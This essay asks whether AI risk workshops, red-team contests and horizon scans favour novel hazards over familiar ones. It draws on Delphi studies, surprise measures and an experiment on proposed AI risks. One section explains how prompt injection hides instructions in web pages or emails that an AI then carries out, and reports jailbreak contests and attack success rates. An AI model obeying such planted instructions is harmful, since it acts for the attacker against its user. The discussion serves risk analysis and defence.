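# Do AI risk workshops neglect familiar hazards in favour of novel ones?

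## Risk workshops and the argument that they neglect familiar hazards

A risk workshop is a session in which people try to identify or rank hazards. A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a chatbot that flatters its users or a software tool that leaks their data. A risk is a hazard together with how likely and how bad the harm would be. Governments, companies and research institutes hold risk workshops to find out what could go wrong with artificial intelligence (AI). Three common formats are the horizon scan, the foresight workshop and the red-team exercise.

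Critics say that the people who run risk workshops favour surprising failures, and that effort goes into these while familiar hazards continue to do damage. Jen Weedon, for example, has made a complaint of this kind about a red-teaming contest run by OpenAI. The argument combines claims about workshops, budgets and harm, and evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

### The three formats

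A horizon scan is a structured search for emerging issues that few people in a field yet know about. Participants contribute what they have picked up from papers, news, conferences and colleagues, and the organisers produce a short list with a brief description of each item. One example, which covers much more than AI, is *Risks on the horizon* (2024), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The centre's researchers sketched several possible futures, identified 40 risks, and surveyed people on how far each risk would reach and how severe it would be. Respondents judged three of the 40 potentially existential for humanity. Two were familiar hazards, environmental degradation and environmental disasters, and the third was "loss of power by humans".

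That survey used the Delphi method, which is common in this field. RAND, an American research organisation, developed it in the 1950s. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, a panel of experts answers the same questions over two or more rounds. After each round, a facilitator sends everyone an anonymised summary of the answers and the reasons for them. Experts with extreme answers have to justify them, and anyone may revise their answers. The anonymity is meant to stop people from simply agreeing with the most senior person.

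Nothing in that procedure favours novel risks, and its results depend on what the organisers ask. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) took 272 experts through three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them finished all three. The experts did not propose risks themselves but rated 24 categories that earlier researchers had distilled from 1,725 entries in 74 existing frameworks. They rated severity, not novelty, with each expert spreading 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

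In a foresight workshop, participants work out possible futures and their consequences. For *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026), Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia ran ten such workshops with 54 people, who considered either a chatbot companion or a tool for allocating donor kidneys. Some teams used a method called the Futures Wheel. The team writes the AI application in the middle of a sheet, imagines that it has become mainstream, and asks what happens next. An answer goes into the first ring if everyone agrees it is plausible. The team then asks the same question about those answers to fill a second ring, and repeats the step for a third. Afterwards, participants mark each impact as good, bad or neutral, group the impacts, and propose remedies for the bad ones.

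Foresight sessions for governments tend to produce scenarios and advice rather than lists of hazards. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, based its *AI National Security Scenarios* on a full-day exercise it hosted with Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. Partnership on AI's *Planning for more than one future* describes a workshop in which participants worked with two futures. A scenarios report and a set of recommendations were to follow.

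A red-team exercise is a session or contest in which people probe a system for failures before others encounter them. Participants get access to the system and a rule for what counts as a success, and they return a record of the attacks that worked. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs a public contest of this kind. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported in October that the new version is built around AI agents (systems that carry out tasks largely on their own) and offers $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models, which means getting past their safeguards. Microsoft has set up an External Red Team Alliance with universities and regional experts, and Siva Kumar (2026), in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, says one of the alliance's purposes is to identify emerging AI risks. Govers and colleagues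 cite a review which found that non-disclosure agreements generally hide red-teaming, so the public contests may be a poor guide to what companies do in private.

### Four places where a hazard can drop out

In a risk workshop, participants propose hazards and then judge them, the organisers select some for the final product, and an organisation may act on the result. A familiar hazard can gain or lose attention at any of these four stages, and the reasons differ by stage.

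What people propose depends a good deal on how the organisers set them going. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026), a study of 40 people who brainstormed about a chatbot companion, the researchers chose the Futures Wheel partly because it pushes participants past the obvious risks. They also gave each team some starting risks. Teams whose starting risks came from a simulated network of AI agents went on to find more second- and third-order risks than teams whose starting risks came from human practitioners. So the push away from the obvious can come from the method, and also from the examples on the table. (It need not be a push towards novelty, though. A third-order consequence of a chatbot companion could be something as old as loneliness.)

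How experts rank a hazard can depend on what they are asked. Saeri and colleagues had experts rate the severity of risks and also name the three kinds that worried them most. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it came eighth among these worries but twentieth by severity. Part of the gap may reflect who answered, since experts rated severity only in areas they knew and could pick their worries from the whole list. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside a person's own field may owe some of their rank to how strongly they stand out. They also allow that the severity scale may have missed something the experts cared about.

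The organisers then cut the list. *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice* (Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland, 2024) describes an annual scan of conservation issues that ends with 15 items, however many the participants propose. Some organisers count novelty in an item's favour at this stage. *Facing the future* (Könnölä, Salo and colleagues) describes an exercise in which the European Commission's researchers did this. A hazard can be dropped under such a rule even if every participant thinks it is grave.

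Wintle and colleagues note that the decision about which issues to act on typically comes after the scan, and it is usually made elsewhere. They add that useful findings may not be acted on, and that this is more likely when researchers held the scan on their own initiative than when policymakers asked for it. This matters for the critics' case because listing an issue does not allocate money to it. If nobody follows up a scan's novel items, the scan can hardly have diverted resources from familiar ones.

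### The charge in four premises

Put as an argument, the complaint needs all of the following:

1. Risk workshops favour novel hazards over familiar ones of equal or greater seriousness.
2. This lowers the effort spent on familiar hazards.
3. No other process makes up the loss.
4. The hazards that lose out cause serious harm.

The claim that workshops favour novelty is a comparison between hazards of similar seriousness. A final list full of unfamiliar hazards doesn't support the claim if those hazards are also the most serious. To refute it, a study would need to pair well-known hazards with unfamiliar ones that independent evidence rates as about equally serious, and show that the well-known ones reach the final lists at least as often. Some published lists already count against the crudest version of the claim, that workshops overlook familiar hazards altogether. *Assessing potential future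 artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, a report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that draws on an expert group it convened, lists ten priority risks. They include fraud, disinformation and worsening inequality, all of which are familiar. But a list of ten doesn't show which hazards were left out, and a result for expert panels wouldn't apply to contests that pay for attacks.

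The claim about lost effort is that work on novel hazards causes a fall in work on familiar ones, which economists would call crowding out. Testing it requires evidence on staff hours, money, tests and repairs. The claim fails if an organisation's spending on known hazards holds steady or rises after it takes up new ones, and comparable organisations that held no workshop show no better record. The workshop itself rarely takes up most of the resources. A full-day exercise like the Canadian one takes each participant a day, so any serious loss would have to come from what the host does afterwards.

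Workshops could favour novel hazards without reducing the effort spent on familiar ones elsewhere. Suppose a company pays outsiders to find new attacks and rejects every report of a known one. Its own engineers, who have a separate budget, still spend as much time as before repairing known weaknesses.

Saeri and colleagues point out that even well-understood risks can persist when responsibility for them is diffuse, or when the people who could fix them are not the people who get hurt. An organisation with either problem could stop holding risk workshops and still neglect the same hazards.

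Even if workshops do put less effort into familiar hazards, the critics' argument also requires that nothing else makes up for it, and organisations have other ways of keeping track of known hazards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways of identifying risks. One is to work from documented lists, such as taxonomies and repositories, and the other is to ask experts and affected people open-ended questions. Organisations commonly then enter the results in a risk register, a running record of the risks and how they were found. There are also public databases of AI incidents. To refute the critics on this point, someone would need to trace the hazards that a workshop dropped and show not only that they appear in a register but also that somebody then deals with them.

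Incident databases may be less reliable than they seem at catching hazards that workshops miss. Ziosi and colleagues observe that many of these databases rely on voluntary reports, which may favour the events that draw the most public attention over the most likely or most severe ones. They also find that many leading developers' safety frameworks concentrate on a model's capabilities and tendencies, and give less systematic attention to the setting in which people use it. If attention skews the databases as well as the workshops, both could miss the same hazards.

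The remaining question is whether the neglect does harm, which depends on whether the hazards that workshops pass over are serious and lack effective controls. Familiar AI hazards in general seem hard to dismiss as minor or already controlled. Saeri and colleagues cite privacy violations, discriminatory outputs and deepfake fraud (fraud with AI-generated likenesses of real people) as already harming people daily. When they tested their severity scale, they had to raise the threshold for a "catastrophic" financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already did more than $10 billion of damage a year. The figures don't show whether workshops neglect these particular hazards, and the panel put false information, a long-standing worry, among the five most severe risks.

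### What a horizon scan is supposed to cover

Whether the organisers of a scan are wrong to leave out familiar hazards depends on their remit, and official definitions of horizon scanning differ on whether such hazards belong in a scan. In 2002 Defra, the British environment and food department, defined it as the systematic examination of threats, opportunities and developments "at the margins of current thinking and planning". The same definition, quoted by Könnölä and colleagues, adds that a scan may explore "novel and unexpected issues, as well as persistent problems or trends". These two parts conflict somewhat, since a persistent problem is seldom at the margins of anyone's thinking. A British government committee apparently noticed this, as its 2004 version, which the encyclopaedia article *Horizon scanning* reproduces, covers developments at the margins but is not restricted to them.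 Victor van Rij's 2010 definition, which Amanatidou (2012) adopts in *On concepts and methods in horizon scanning*, also allows for persistent problems.

Other definitions are narrower. *A Bibliometric Horizon Scanning Methodology for Identifying Emerging Topics* (2022) gives the OECD's definition, which is about detecting early signs of important developments, with an emphasis on new technology. *The need for environmental horizon scanning* (Sutherland and Woodroof, 2009) limits the search to threats and opportunities that are "currently poorly recognized". Defra's recent practice also leans towards change. Its *Weak signals and trend analysis* (2025) describes a project to capture faint early signs of change, emerging trends and global megatrends.

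Under the narrower definitions, a scan that omits a well-known hazard is working as intended. Defra's 2002 definition partly supports the critics, because the phrase "may explore" allows a scan to cover persistent problems but doesn't require it to. Wintle and colleagues make a more practical distinction between exploratory scanning, which looks for the first signals of something new, and issue-centred scanning, which follows up issues already identified. If an organisation pays only for exploratory scans, the critics' objection is more to whoever chose that coverage than to the workshop participants.

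### The opposite complaint

Critics also blame organisations for failing to imagine new dangers. Sutherland and Woodroof write that issues keep taking policymakers by surprise, although many of them were foreseeable with hindsight, and propose routine scanning as a cure. The qualification "with hindsight" matters, because after almost any disaster it is possible to find someone who saw it coming. But there are other reasons for the worry. Ziosi and colleagues, who are concerned about a bias towards familiar hazards, list unknown risks and unprecedented events among the unsolved problems of managing advanced AI. Incident databases hold only what has already happened, and engineers developed many of the standard techniques for systems far more bounded and predictable than a general-purpose model. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) has a similar purpose, offering policymakers five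 different futures against which to test their assumptions.

Both complaints can be true of the same organisation. A company might leave a known data leak unrepaired for a year and also be surprised by a failure that none of its staff had thought of. Staff missed that failure when they were proposing hazards, whereas they knew about the leak and did not act. Encouraging more unfamiliar ideas at the proposal stage would help with the first problem and would not necessarily make repairs less likely, unless the two kinds of hazard had to compete for a place on a short list or for the same people's time.

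## What makes a hazard novel, surprising or well understood, and when novelty deserves weight

Critics who say that workshops favour "new" failures could mean failures that participants have never heard of, that surprise them, or that nobody can explain yet. A data leak that staff have known about for a year can still surprise them if they thought somebody had closed it. *Novelty Knows No Boundaries* recounts how the experimental psychologist Daniel Berlyne complained, between the 1950s and 1970s, that people were confusing novelty with "change, surprisingness, and incongruity". *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) found that many researchers still used "novelty" and "surprise" more or less interchangeably.

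### Novelty, surprise and salience

A hazard's novelty depends on the group considering it. The fewer members who have heard of the hazard before, the more novel it is to that group. A workshop can measure this with a show of hands. A hazard that one person in ten has heard of is novel to that room, while one that nine in ten have heard of is well known there. A novelty criterion selects hazards on this basis, either by scoring unfamiliar hazards higher or by removing well-known ones, as some horizon scans do.

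Surprise is how far a piece of evidence changes what someone believes. According to Barto and colleagues, a person judges whether something is novel by searching memory for an earlier encounter, and whether it is surprising by comparing it with an expectation. A fourth leak from the same tool isn't novel to an engineer who has dealt with three, but it is surprising if the engineer was sure the last repair had worked. Conversely, a team that expects any new software to have a few odd bugs may find one that nobody has ever described and barely change its beliefs.

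Novelty and surprise seem to affect behaviour differently. *Novelty is not surprise*, a study of people making sequences of choices, measured novelty by how rarely a participant had reached a given state, and surprise by how unexpected the next state was, given the current state and the action the participant had just chosen. Novelty drew participants to explore, while surprise changed how fast they revised what they had learned. A laboratory task is very different from a meeting about AI, but the result makes it plausible that a workshop could satisfy people's interest in unfamiliar hazards without changing anyone's mind.

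Salience is how strongly something draws attention compared with what surrounds it. In *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* (2005), Itti and Baldi give the example of a light that blinks against a still background. The light stands out for as long as it blinks, but it surprises viewers only briefly because they soon expect the next blink. The equivalent in a workshop might be a hazard with a lurid story that everyone has heard before and still talks about.

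### Measuring surprise

Itti and Baldi also gave surprise a formula. An observer starts with some degree of belief in each of several hypotheses, meets new evidence, and revises those beliefs by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities. The surprise is the distance between the old beliefs and the new ones:

surprise = Σ P(M|D) × log₂( P(M|D) / P(M) )

Here M stands for a hypothesis, D for the evidence, P(M) for the belief in the hypothesis beforehand (the prior) and P(M|D) for the belief afterwards (the posterior). For each hypothesis, divide the new belief by the old one, take the logarithm to base 2, and multiply by the new belief. Then add up the results. Statisticians call the total the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the posterior from the prior. If the evidence leaves every belief where it was, each ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and so is the surprise. With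 base-2 logarithms the answer comes in bits, which Itti and Baldi proposed to call "wows". (They write an integral, to cover continuous ranges of hypotheses. The sum is the form in *Seeing the Error in My “Bayes”*, where it correlated with how children's pupils responded after they had made a prediction.)

An example with invented numbers shows what the formula does. Suppose a security team gives a 1% chance that a newly proposed hazard is real. Somebody then demonstrates it, not quite convincingly, and the team moves to 20%. There are two hypotheses. "Real" has gone from 1% to 20%, and "not real" from 99% to 80%:

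0.20 × log₂(0.20/0.01) + 0.80 × log₂(0.80/0.99) ≈ 0.864 − 0.246 ≈ 0.62 bits

The same team is already 95% sure of another, well-known hazard, and a fresh report takes it to 96%:

0.96 × log₂(0.96/0.95) + 0.04 × log₂(0.04/0.05) ≈ 0.0145 − 0.0129 ≈ 0.002 bits

The demonstration is nearly 400 times as surprising as the report. Suppose that either hazard, if real, would cause a loss of 100 units. The expected loss is then 20 for the new hazard and 96 for the known one. A manager who divided repair money in proportion to surprise would give almost all of it to the new hazard, which has about a fifth of the known hazard's expected loss.

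Surprise is still a decent guide to which estimates the manager should revisit, though it is a bad way to decide how much money each hazard deserves. The demonstration raised the expected loss from the new hazard by 19 units, whereas the report raised the expected loss from the known one by only 1. Last month's budget is therefore badly out of date on the new hazard and about right on the known one, if it was right to begin with.

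Surprise also doesn't measure danger. A reassuring test that took the team's estimate from 20% back down to 1% would score about 0.26 bits. Rare evidence isn't necessarily surprising either. Itti and Baldi describe evidence that is very improbable under both of two hypotheses. A method that looks for outliers would flag it, but it carries very little surprise because it doesn't help anyone choose between the hypotheses. A bizarre chatbot transcript can be like this. If it would be equally improbable whether or not the chatbot has a dangerous flaw, it shouldn't change anyone's opinion of the flaw, however widely the transcript is shared.

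The score also depends on which belief we ask about. Suppose a report of a well-known leak hardly affects a director's belief that the leak exists, but cuts the director's confidence that someone has it under control from 90% to 40%. For the belief about control, the report scores about 1.1 bits, more than the demonstration of the new hazard did. A director who says "we knew that already" about the leak may therefore still have learned something new about its repair.

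It is less clear how well the formula matches what people find surprising. Itti and Baldi tested it by tracking the eye movements of eight people watching video clips, with four viewers for each clip. They found that 72% of gaze shifts landed on spots more surprising than average, rising to 84% where all four viewers looked at the same place. Surprise predicted gaze nearly 20% better than a measure of salience. But Itti and Baldi computed surprise from colour, motion and other low-level features of the picture, not from what the viewers believed about the world, so the result is weak evidence about which hazards a committee would pick. *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences* reports that Bayesian surprise predicted listeners' ratings of unpredictability much worse than Shannon surprisal, a simpler measure that depends only on how improbable each sound is. The formula is probably best taken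 as a clear definition of a change of mind, and it may not predict what a group of people will find surprising.

### Known, understood and controlled

A hazard is well known if most of the relevant people have heard of it. It is well understood if its causes and effects are established, whether or not anyone can prevent it. It is controlled if an effective measure against it is in place and somebody maintains that measure. People can easily confuse these three when they call a hazard "familiar", and the confusion matters because only control is a reason to stop working on a hazard.

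Prompt injection is well known and largely understood, but nobody has solved it. In this attack, someone hides an instruction in material that an AI system will read, such as a web page or an email, and the system carries it out as though its user had asked. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the hazard to the way language models work. A model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, and that text has no boundary between the developer's instructions and anybody else's words. Developers can label or screen outside material, or train a model to give some instructions priority, but these measures add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, so David C thinks there may never be a complete cure. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains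 Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports much the same diagnosis from Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which ranks prompt injection first among attacks on language-model applications. Fogel adds that the consequences have grown, because an attack that once produced a bad answer can now make an agent take a chain of real actions.

Even so, defences have improved a great deal. OpenAI describes its GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser test scenarios when two protective layers were running, one that screens incoming material and another that blocks dangerous actions. Without these layers, the attackers' success rate was 3.7%.

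The rate also depends heavily on the attacker. In September 2026 Anthropic published test results for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1. On a benchmark that Gray Swan had built from attacks in its contests, an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 1.0% of the time. Gray Swan also trained a stronger automated attacker on the same 40 coding scenarios used to test it. With 200 tries at each scenario, this attacker succeeded at least once in 38 of them. All of those successes came from requests that a filter had passed to an older model, and Anthropic regards the test as harsher than real conditions. With additional screening, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios.

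So "controlled" describes a hazard in a particular setting, with a given model, given protections and attackers of roughly known skill. That control can also lapse. The Decoder reports a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 tries on the Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic later reported 4.8% for the same model, on a test set with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Other test conditions changed too, so the newer attacks may not account for the whole rise, but nobody would have seen it without rerunning the test.

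A default password, by contrast, is a well-understood hazard. A device leaves the factory with a password printed in its manual, and the buyer never changes it. Everyone in security knows about the problem, its cause needs no research, and the fix takes a minute, but the hazard is uncontrolled until someone changes the password. David C describes something similar on a larger scale in SQL injection, where an attacker types text into a web page and the database behind it runs the text as a command. Security specialists first described it in the 1990s, and developers can prevent it by keeping commands and data strictly apart. Attacks still peaked around 2010, when few of the many websites that relied on such databases had dealt with the problem. It took a decade of break-ins and leaks to bring about the better defaults that have since made it rare.

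Critics who say workshops neglect familiar hazards should specify which kind they mean. Some, such as prompt injection, still need research, and a contest that turns up unfamiliar attacks is one way to do it. Others, such as default passwords, only need someone with a list of devices and a few hours to change them. A day of brainstorming will add nothing to what people know about default passwords, though participants might notice that nobody is responsible for changing them.

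Some hazards are well known to specialists but unknown to their boards. David C writes that even experienced web developers don't understand prompt injection well, and that many security professionals assume it works like SQL injection, so they may expect a similar fix. David C also thinks the people responsible for the risk need to know that some of it will remain whatever product they buy. Specialists in AI security already know all this. If ten of them held a workshop and struck out every hazard that most of them had heard of, they would strike out prompt injection, and a board that learned about AI hazards only from their report would never hear of it. The mistake would be judging novelty by what the specialists know rather than by what the board knows.

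Novelty also depends on how finely someone divides hazards. A prompt injection in an untried form is a new attack but an old hazard. Such attacks are worth having because, as Anthropic warns, fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, since a model may withstand all of them and still fall to a new approach. Repeated attacks are worth much less. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that a larger set of red-team attacks may include many unrecognised repeats of the same one, and that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. Gray Swan removed duplicates before it chose the attacks for its benchmark. Discounting repeated attacks is therefore good practice, but the same reasoning does not justify discounting repeated hazards, and an organiser could easily write a rule that does so by accident.

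### The case for giving weight to novelty

The best defence of novelty is that workshops should spend their time where it can change decisions. An hour on a hazard that nobody has considered may change more than another session confirming that a hazard is serious when everyone already accepts that it is. Barto and colleagues describe a version of this idea from machine learning. Schmidhuber and colleagues proposed rewarding a learning program with what amounts to Bayesian surprise, so that it explores the parts of its environment where it can still learn something and avoids both the parts it has mastered and those with no pattern to learn.

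To see what the defence needs, it helps to put a value on an hour of a workshop's time:

value of an hour = expected harm × chance that the hour leads to a fix × share of the harm that the fix removes

Suppose a familiar hazard has an expected harm of 100 units (the numbers are again invented). An hour spent on it has a 2% chance of leading to a fix that would remove 30% of the harm, so the hour reduces expected harm by 100 × 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.6 units. A novel hazard has an expected harm of 5 units, but nobody has tried the easy remedies yet. An hour spent on it has a 20% chance of leading to a fix that would remove 40% of the harm, which gives a reduction of 5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.4 units. The hour does more good on the familiar hazard, but only 1.5 times as much, even though that hazard's expected harm is 20 times as large.

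Now suppose the familiar hazard already has an owner with staff and a budget. The owner would have made most of the workshop's possible fixes anyway. The chance that the hour makes the difference drops to, say, 0.2%, and the value of the hour drops to 100 × 0.002 × 0.3 = 0.06 units. An hour on the novel hazard is now worth nearly seven times as much, although the familiar hazard is exactly as harmful as before. This is the division-of-labour defence, in which security and maintenance staff look after the known hazards and the workshop does the searching that nobody else is assigned to do.

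This arithmetic is sound, and it shows that a workshop shouldn't simply work down a list in order of harm. But the formula doesn't include novelty. An unfamiliar hazard scores zero if nobody can do anything about it. Organisers who give points for unfamiliarity are using it as a stand-in for the chance of a fix, and it can be a poor one. The default password, for example, has no novelty at all. If its expected harm is 10 and an hour has an even chance of getting somebody to change it, which would remove all of the harm, that hour is worth 5 units, more than eight times the 0.6 for the familiar hazard without an owner.

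The ranking is also sensitive to small errors in the estimates. In the case without an owner, the familiar hazard ranks below the novel one if its own chance of a fix is under about 1.3%. Guessing 1% instead of 2% would therefore reverse the ranking, and it's hard to imagine anyone knowing the number that precisely. The expected harm from a novel hazard may be even harder to estimate, because there are few or no incidents to count.

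### Where the defence can fail

The division of labour works only if somebody really owns the known hazard. Listing a name in a risk register isn't enough to lower the workshop's chance of producing a fix from 2% to 0.2%. The owner needs money, time, and authority over whoever has to make the change. Without these, the repairs aren't already under way, and the workshop's hour is again worth about 0.6. It could be worth more, since a fix delayed for years because nobody could approve it may go through quickly once somebody senior hears of it.

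Such owners may be uncommon. Website developers could have prevented SQL injection, but for years few did. Poireault quotes Fogel's view that most organisations are deploying AI agents "faster than they can govern them", which suggests that any owner of those hazards has little time to spare. Other teams surely vary in how much they cover of what workshops leave out, so an organiser who relies on them could at least ask, before the session, who owns each omitted hazard and what that person has done about it in the past year. If nobody can say, the hazard should stay on the agenda.

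The comparison with a learning program fails at the same point. A program rewarded for surprise will move on from a hazard once it has learned all there is to learn about it, whether or not anyone has fixed it. That is a reasonable way to build a learning program, but a workshop can copy it only if somebody else takes over work on the hazard when the participants lose interest.

The defence also depends on the assumption that repeating a known finding cannot raise its priority. Bayesian surprise seems to support this. People respond less to something each time they meet it again, and *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* explains the decline as a fall in Bayesian surprise, because people have less left to update. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) lists a related tendency, "posterior stubbornness", as one of the measure's defects, meaning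 that a new observation counts for less as the observer absorbs more evidence.

A director can believe for years that a leak exists and still give it low priority. A tenth report will barely change that belief, but it can show that leaks have become more frequent or that last year's repair failed, and the director may have thought otherwise. A report about a hazard everyone knew could therefore cut a director's confidence in the controls from 90% to 40%. Repetition may also prompt action without changing anyone's beliefs, because a manager who could ignore one complaint may find it awkward to ignore ten written ones.

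Repetition can also dull readers' attention. If staff report the same finding in the same words every year, readers may only learn to skip that page. A repeated finding is probably more likely to change priorities if it includes something the reader doesn't know, such as this year's cost or the date by which someone had promised a repair.

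## Which AI risks people propose when asked

In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) asked people what could go wrong with four uses of AI and had experts rate how novel the answers were. Most of the answers were fairly ordinary. This is the most direct evidence on whether any preference for novel hazards in risk workshops starts with participants, who might suggest strange failures and leave out ordinary ones.

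### An experiment with four AI products

The four products were at different stages of development. Companion chatbots, which talk to lonely people, are already in wide use. A soft toy that answers children's questions about science existed as an early version. Companies were running small trials of griefbots, which use old messages to imitate a dead relative. The last product was a hypothetical "death app" that would match people seeking an assisted death with providers.

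Forty-two domain experts and 42 laypeople took part. The experts on the toy worked in education, those on the griefbot were psychologists, those on the death app were doctors and nurses, and those on the companion were software engineers, product developers and designers. Forty-eight people worked unaided, six experts and six laypeople for each product. The other 36 could ask an AI system for suggestions, and they covered every product except the companion.

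Each person read a description of the product, its users and its known limitations, then filled in an on-screen Futures Wheel, working outwards through three rounds of consequences. To take an invented example, someone considering the companion might write "people talk to the chatbot every evening", then "they see their friends less", then "local clubs lose their members". Fröhling and colleagues then used language models to separate the risks from the benefits and remove duplicates, which left 89 human risks.

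The researchers also ran the exercise with six AI agents as simulated participants, each assigned an attitude such as "alarmed" or "enthusiastic" for balance. In a pilot without these attitudes, over 90% of the final-round consequences were risks. The agents went through the same three rounds, and the researchers repeated this 30 times for each product.

A panel of 170 experts rated 110 of the risks the agents proposed, and a separate panel of 120 rated the risks people proposed. The raters didn't know whether a person or a machine had proposed a risk. They scored each risk's likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, and used the same scale to rate their agreement with several statements about it. The statement for novelty was that they had not heard about the risk before, and the one for originality was that it was "ingenious, imaginative, or surprising".

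### How novel the proposals were

In the main text of their paper, Fröhling and colleagues report that the human risks averaged between 1 and 2.3 on novelty and originality for most products, and that raters judged them more likely and more severe than the agents' risks. The tables in the paper's appendix disagree. They give these averages for the risks that people proposed unaided and for the agents' risks:

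| Product | Proposed by | Novelty | Originality | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI toy | People | 3.11 | 3.35 | 3.71 | 3.44 |
| AI toy | Agents | 2.88 | 3.20 | 3.79 | 3.69 |
| Griefbot | People | 2.78 | 2.71 | 3.12 | 3.40 |
| Griefbot | Agents | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.71 | 3.68 |
| Death app | People | 2.98 | 3.03 | 3.81 | 3.54 |
| Death app | Agents | 2.88 | 3.21 | 3.79 | 3.78 |

The tables are probably more reliable, since they give an average, a spread and a statistical test for each comparison. They show that the risks proposed by people and agents differed very little in novelty. Originality clearly differed only for the griefbot, where the agents scored about half a point higher. The risks people proposed were not generally more likely than the agents' and were somewhat less severe.

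Neither the main text nor the tables suggest that people favour unfamiliar risks. If the main text is right, the raters had heard of most of the risks people proposed. If the tables are right, the raters were on average close to neutral about whether they had. An average near 3 could hide a mixture of very familiar and very unfamiliar risks, but the lists don't look exotic. For the companion, unaided participants wrote that people would become lonelier, that third parties would misuse personal data, and that the chatbot might not know how to respond in a mental health crisis. For the toy, they listed over-reliance, misinformation and identity theft. A few answers about the griefbot were dramatic, such as "Society could collapse", but that worry is hardly new, even if its vividness may affect how likely people think it is.

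Suggestions from an AI system didn't clearly make people's proposals more novel either. Assisted participants had average novelty scores of 2.75 for the toy, 2.89 for the griefbot and 2.84 for the death app. Fröhling and colleagues warn that language models extrapolate from past data, so they tend to produce rearrangements of risks people have already anticipated. The agents in this experiment ran on GPT-4.1 mini, which is now old and weak, and a current model might do better.

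How novel the proposed risks are may depend more on the product than on who proposes them. The agents' risks scored lowest on novelty for the companion (2.64), the most mature product, and highest for the griefbot (2.99). A workshop about a product that hardly exists yet may therefore produce a somewhat less familiar list even if its participants don't prefer novel risks.

The experiment has several limits as evidence about workshops. Fröhling and colleagues recruited participants online, and each worked alone, with no colleagues to impress or prize to win. The experiment therefore couldn't detect a wish to seem original that a real workshop might bring out. Different panels rated the two sets of risks, so a gap of 0.2 points may only mean that one panel was harder to surprise. All the raters also had some experience of AI and of risk assessment, so an idea that was new to the layperson who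 proposed it could have been familiar to them.

The exercise also can't show what people left out, because nobody compared their lists with a record of harm from similar products. Critics assume that workshops neglect familiar hazards in favour of equally serious novel ones, but this experiment tests only whether people propose mainly novel ones. It is fairly good evidence that they don't, because the Futures Wheel is designed to push people past the obvious and they still gave largely recognisable answers.

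### Hazards that are too general to keep

Familiar hazards fared worse in a later part of the study. Fröhling and colleagues interviewed seven specialists, or "domain leaders", about the toy, the griefbot and the death app. Each reviewed a list of risks, removed any that seemed unclear, badly phrased or too limited to affect society as a whole, and placed the rest on a grid of likelihood and impact.

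The leders set some risks aside because they were too generic. One of them said, "Data breaches happen all the time", and added that the problem applied to anything with AI and had no specific connection to griefbots. This leader wanted risks specific to the case, not new ones, and didn't deny that breaches are common or harmful. A data breach would also be unlikely to score well on a similar test in the researchers' own scoring sheet, which had raters judge whether a risk was present only in this specific use of AI.

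Asking workshop participants to be specific can therefore remove a familiar hazard from the list even if nobody prefers novel ones. Suppose a company has 20 AI products, each with an expected loss of 10 units from a data breach (the numbers are invented). One product, the griefbot, also has a hazard that the others lack, with an expected loss of 30. Participants in a workshop on the griefbot will reasonably rank that hazard first, and may strike out the breach because it applies to every product. But if the workshops on all 20 products exclude shared hazards, none will list the breach, even though its expected loss across the company is 200.

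The demand is useful because designers learn little from a risk that fits any product. It can also remove far-fetched risks. Another leader doubted that anyone could trace a collapse of social cohesion to griefbots, and a third objected that "changes in family values" could mean almost anything. An organiser who keeps the demand could move the general hazards to a separate company-wide list with a named owner instead of deleting them.

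The leaders also added 19 risks of their own, including some familiar hazards that everyone else had missed. One was electronic waste from mass-produced AI toys. Waste is an old problem with electronic goods, but neither the agents nor any of the 84 online participants had proposed an environmental risk for any product. Another leader raised a long-standing concern in child protection, asking what would happen if a child told the toy about abuse and no adult ever heard of it.

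### What groups talk about

Most workshops involve discussion, which introduces its own bias. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) demonstrated this with university students who had to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, four bad and four neutral. The other two each had four good points, four bad and eight neutral. The students read about the candidates alone, then met in groups of four to decide.

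In 18 groups, every member read everything, and 83% of these groups chose A. In the other 38, each member read about all four of A's bad points but only two of its eight good ones. No two members of a group read about the same good point, so each group still had all eight between them. Only 18% of these groups chose A. The researchers had told the students that their colleagues might have information they lacked, but discussion didn't help much. Across these 38 groups, between a fifth and a quarter of the students preferred A beforehand, and slightly fewer did afterwards. All seven of these groups that chose A had at least two members who favoured it from the start.

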